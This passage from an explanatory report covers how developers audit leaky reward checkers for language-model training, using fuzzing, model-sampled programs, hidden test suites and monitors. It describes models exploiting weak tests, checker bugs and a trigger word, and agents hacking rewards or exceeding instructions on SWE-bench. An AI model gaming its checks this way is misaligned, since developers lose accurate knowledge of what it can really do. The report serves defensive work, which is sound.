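These results are stronger evidence for the advice to keep revising rewards than for the claim that no fixed reward can ever be enough. The team found weaknesses in particular rewards and showed that particular changes helped, mostly on its own models and private benchmarks. But in the MBPP experiment, a fixed and fairly poor test suite didn't cause exploitation to grow. Both findings could be right, because a small model writing short functions may never discover a weakness that an agent with a command line finds quickly.

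### Testing the checker before and during training

Weak tests are common enough in coding benchmarks that developers should look for them before starting a training run. One way is fuzzing, which means generating many awkward answers and seeing how the checker handles them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran such answers through deliberately buggy checkers and stricter versions of them. The buggy maths checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers, mostly because it took the first number it found as the answer. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing the numbers more strictly reduced it to zero.

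The buggy code checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. It passed any program that printed the expected text, even if the function returned something else. Checking the returned value cut the false accepts to 26, and adding hidden tests removed the rest. These fixes take little effort, and the weaknesses were easy to find. A simple search with no access to the maths checker's code found a rewarded wrong answer within two tries in 94 of 100 trials.

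Ray planted the bugs and wrote the strict checkers, so the checkers' perfect results apply only to the generated cases. A fuzzing set should also include correct answers in unusual forms, to catch a checker that is too strict. Ray's sets for code and for tool commands contained only wrong answers, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored perfectly on them.

An audit can also use the model's own answers. Before training, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* had the model write 16 programs for each task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted well where false accepts would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 is a perfect match). On the tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the test suites for the worst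 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the false accepts.

Sixteen programs don't always expose weak tests. The programs written during training later exposed them in 74 tasks that the first audit had marked as clean. The method also needs a stronger suite to compare against. A developer who has one may decide to train on it, which could be sensible but would require another suite to measure the result.

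For rewards that aren't a simple pass or fail, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often a checker preferred the worse of two explanations. A checker that looked only at the final allow-or-block decision did so 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so the rewards were all the same and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. A reward that ignored padding preferred the worse explanation 20.8% of the time. A model judge with an error rate of 9.0% caused no measurable harm in the one run that used it.

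Such audits measure the checker only on the answers the developer tried, and training changes the answers a model gives. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checker without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Developers should therefore repeat the audit as the model improves. Occasionally using a perfect checker may not undo the damage. In the arithmetic experiments, using one every ten steps kept the model from getting stuck at a mediocre level, but it had to be used every two steps to prevent a collapse. Even then, the model kept producing the word that triggered the false accepts.

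A second, hidden test suite can reveal problems that the first audit missed, if the developer compares its pass rate with the reward at each checkpoint. The developer can use programs that pass only the training tests to write new tests for the reward, but should keep the hidden suite out of the reward. The hidden suite won't catch a copied fix, so the Qwen team also examined what its agents did.

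Some developers now publish how often their models hack rewards or exceed their instructions, but the rates are hard to compare because they depend on the test. In the Qwen team's results, the monitor flagged 51.5% of the unmonitored model's runs on SWE-bench Verified and 30.6% on SWE-bench Pro, using the same definition for both. OpenAI's fall from 48% to zero between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, mentioned earlier, came from a different kind of test. A published rate is more informative if the developer also says whether the model trained against the detector that produced it, as the Qwen team's model did.
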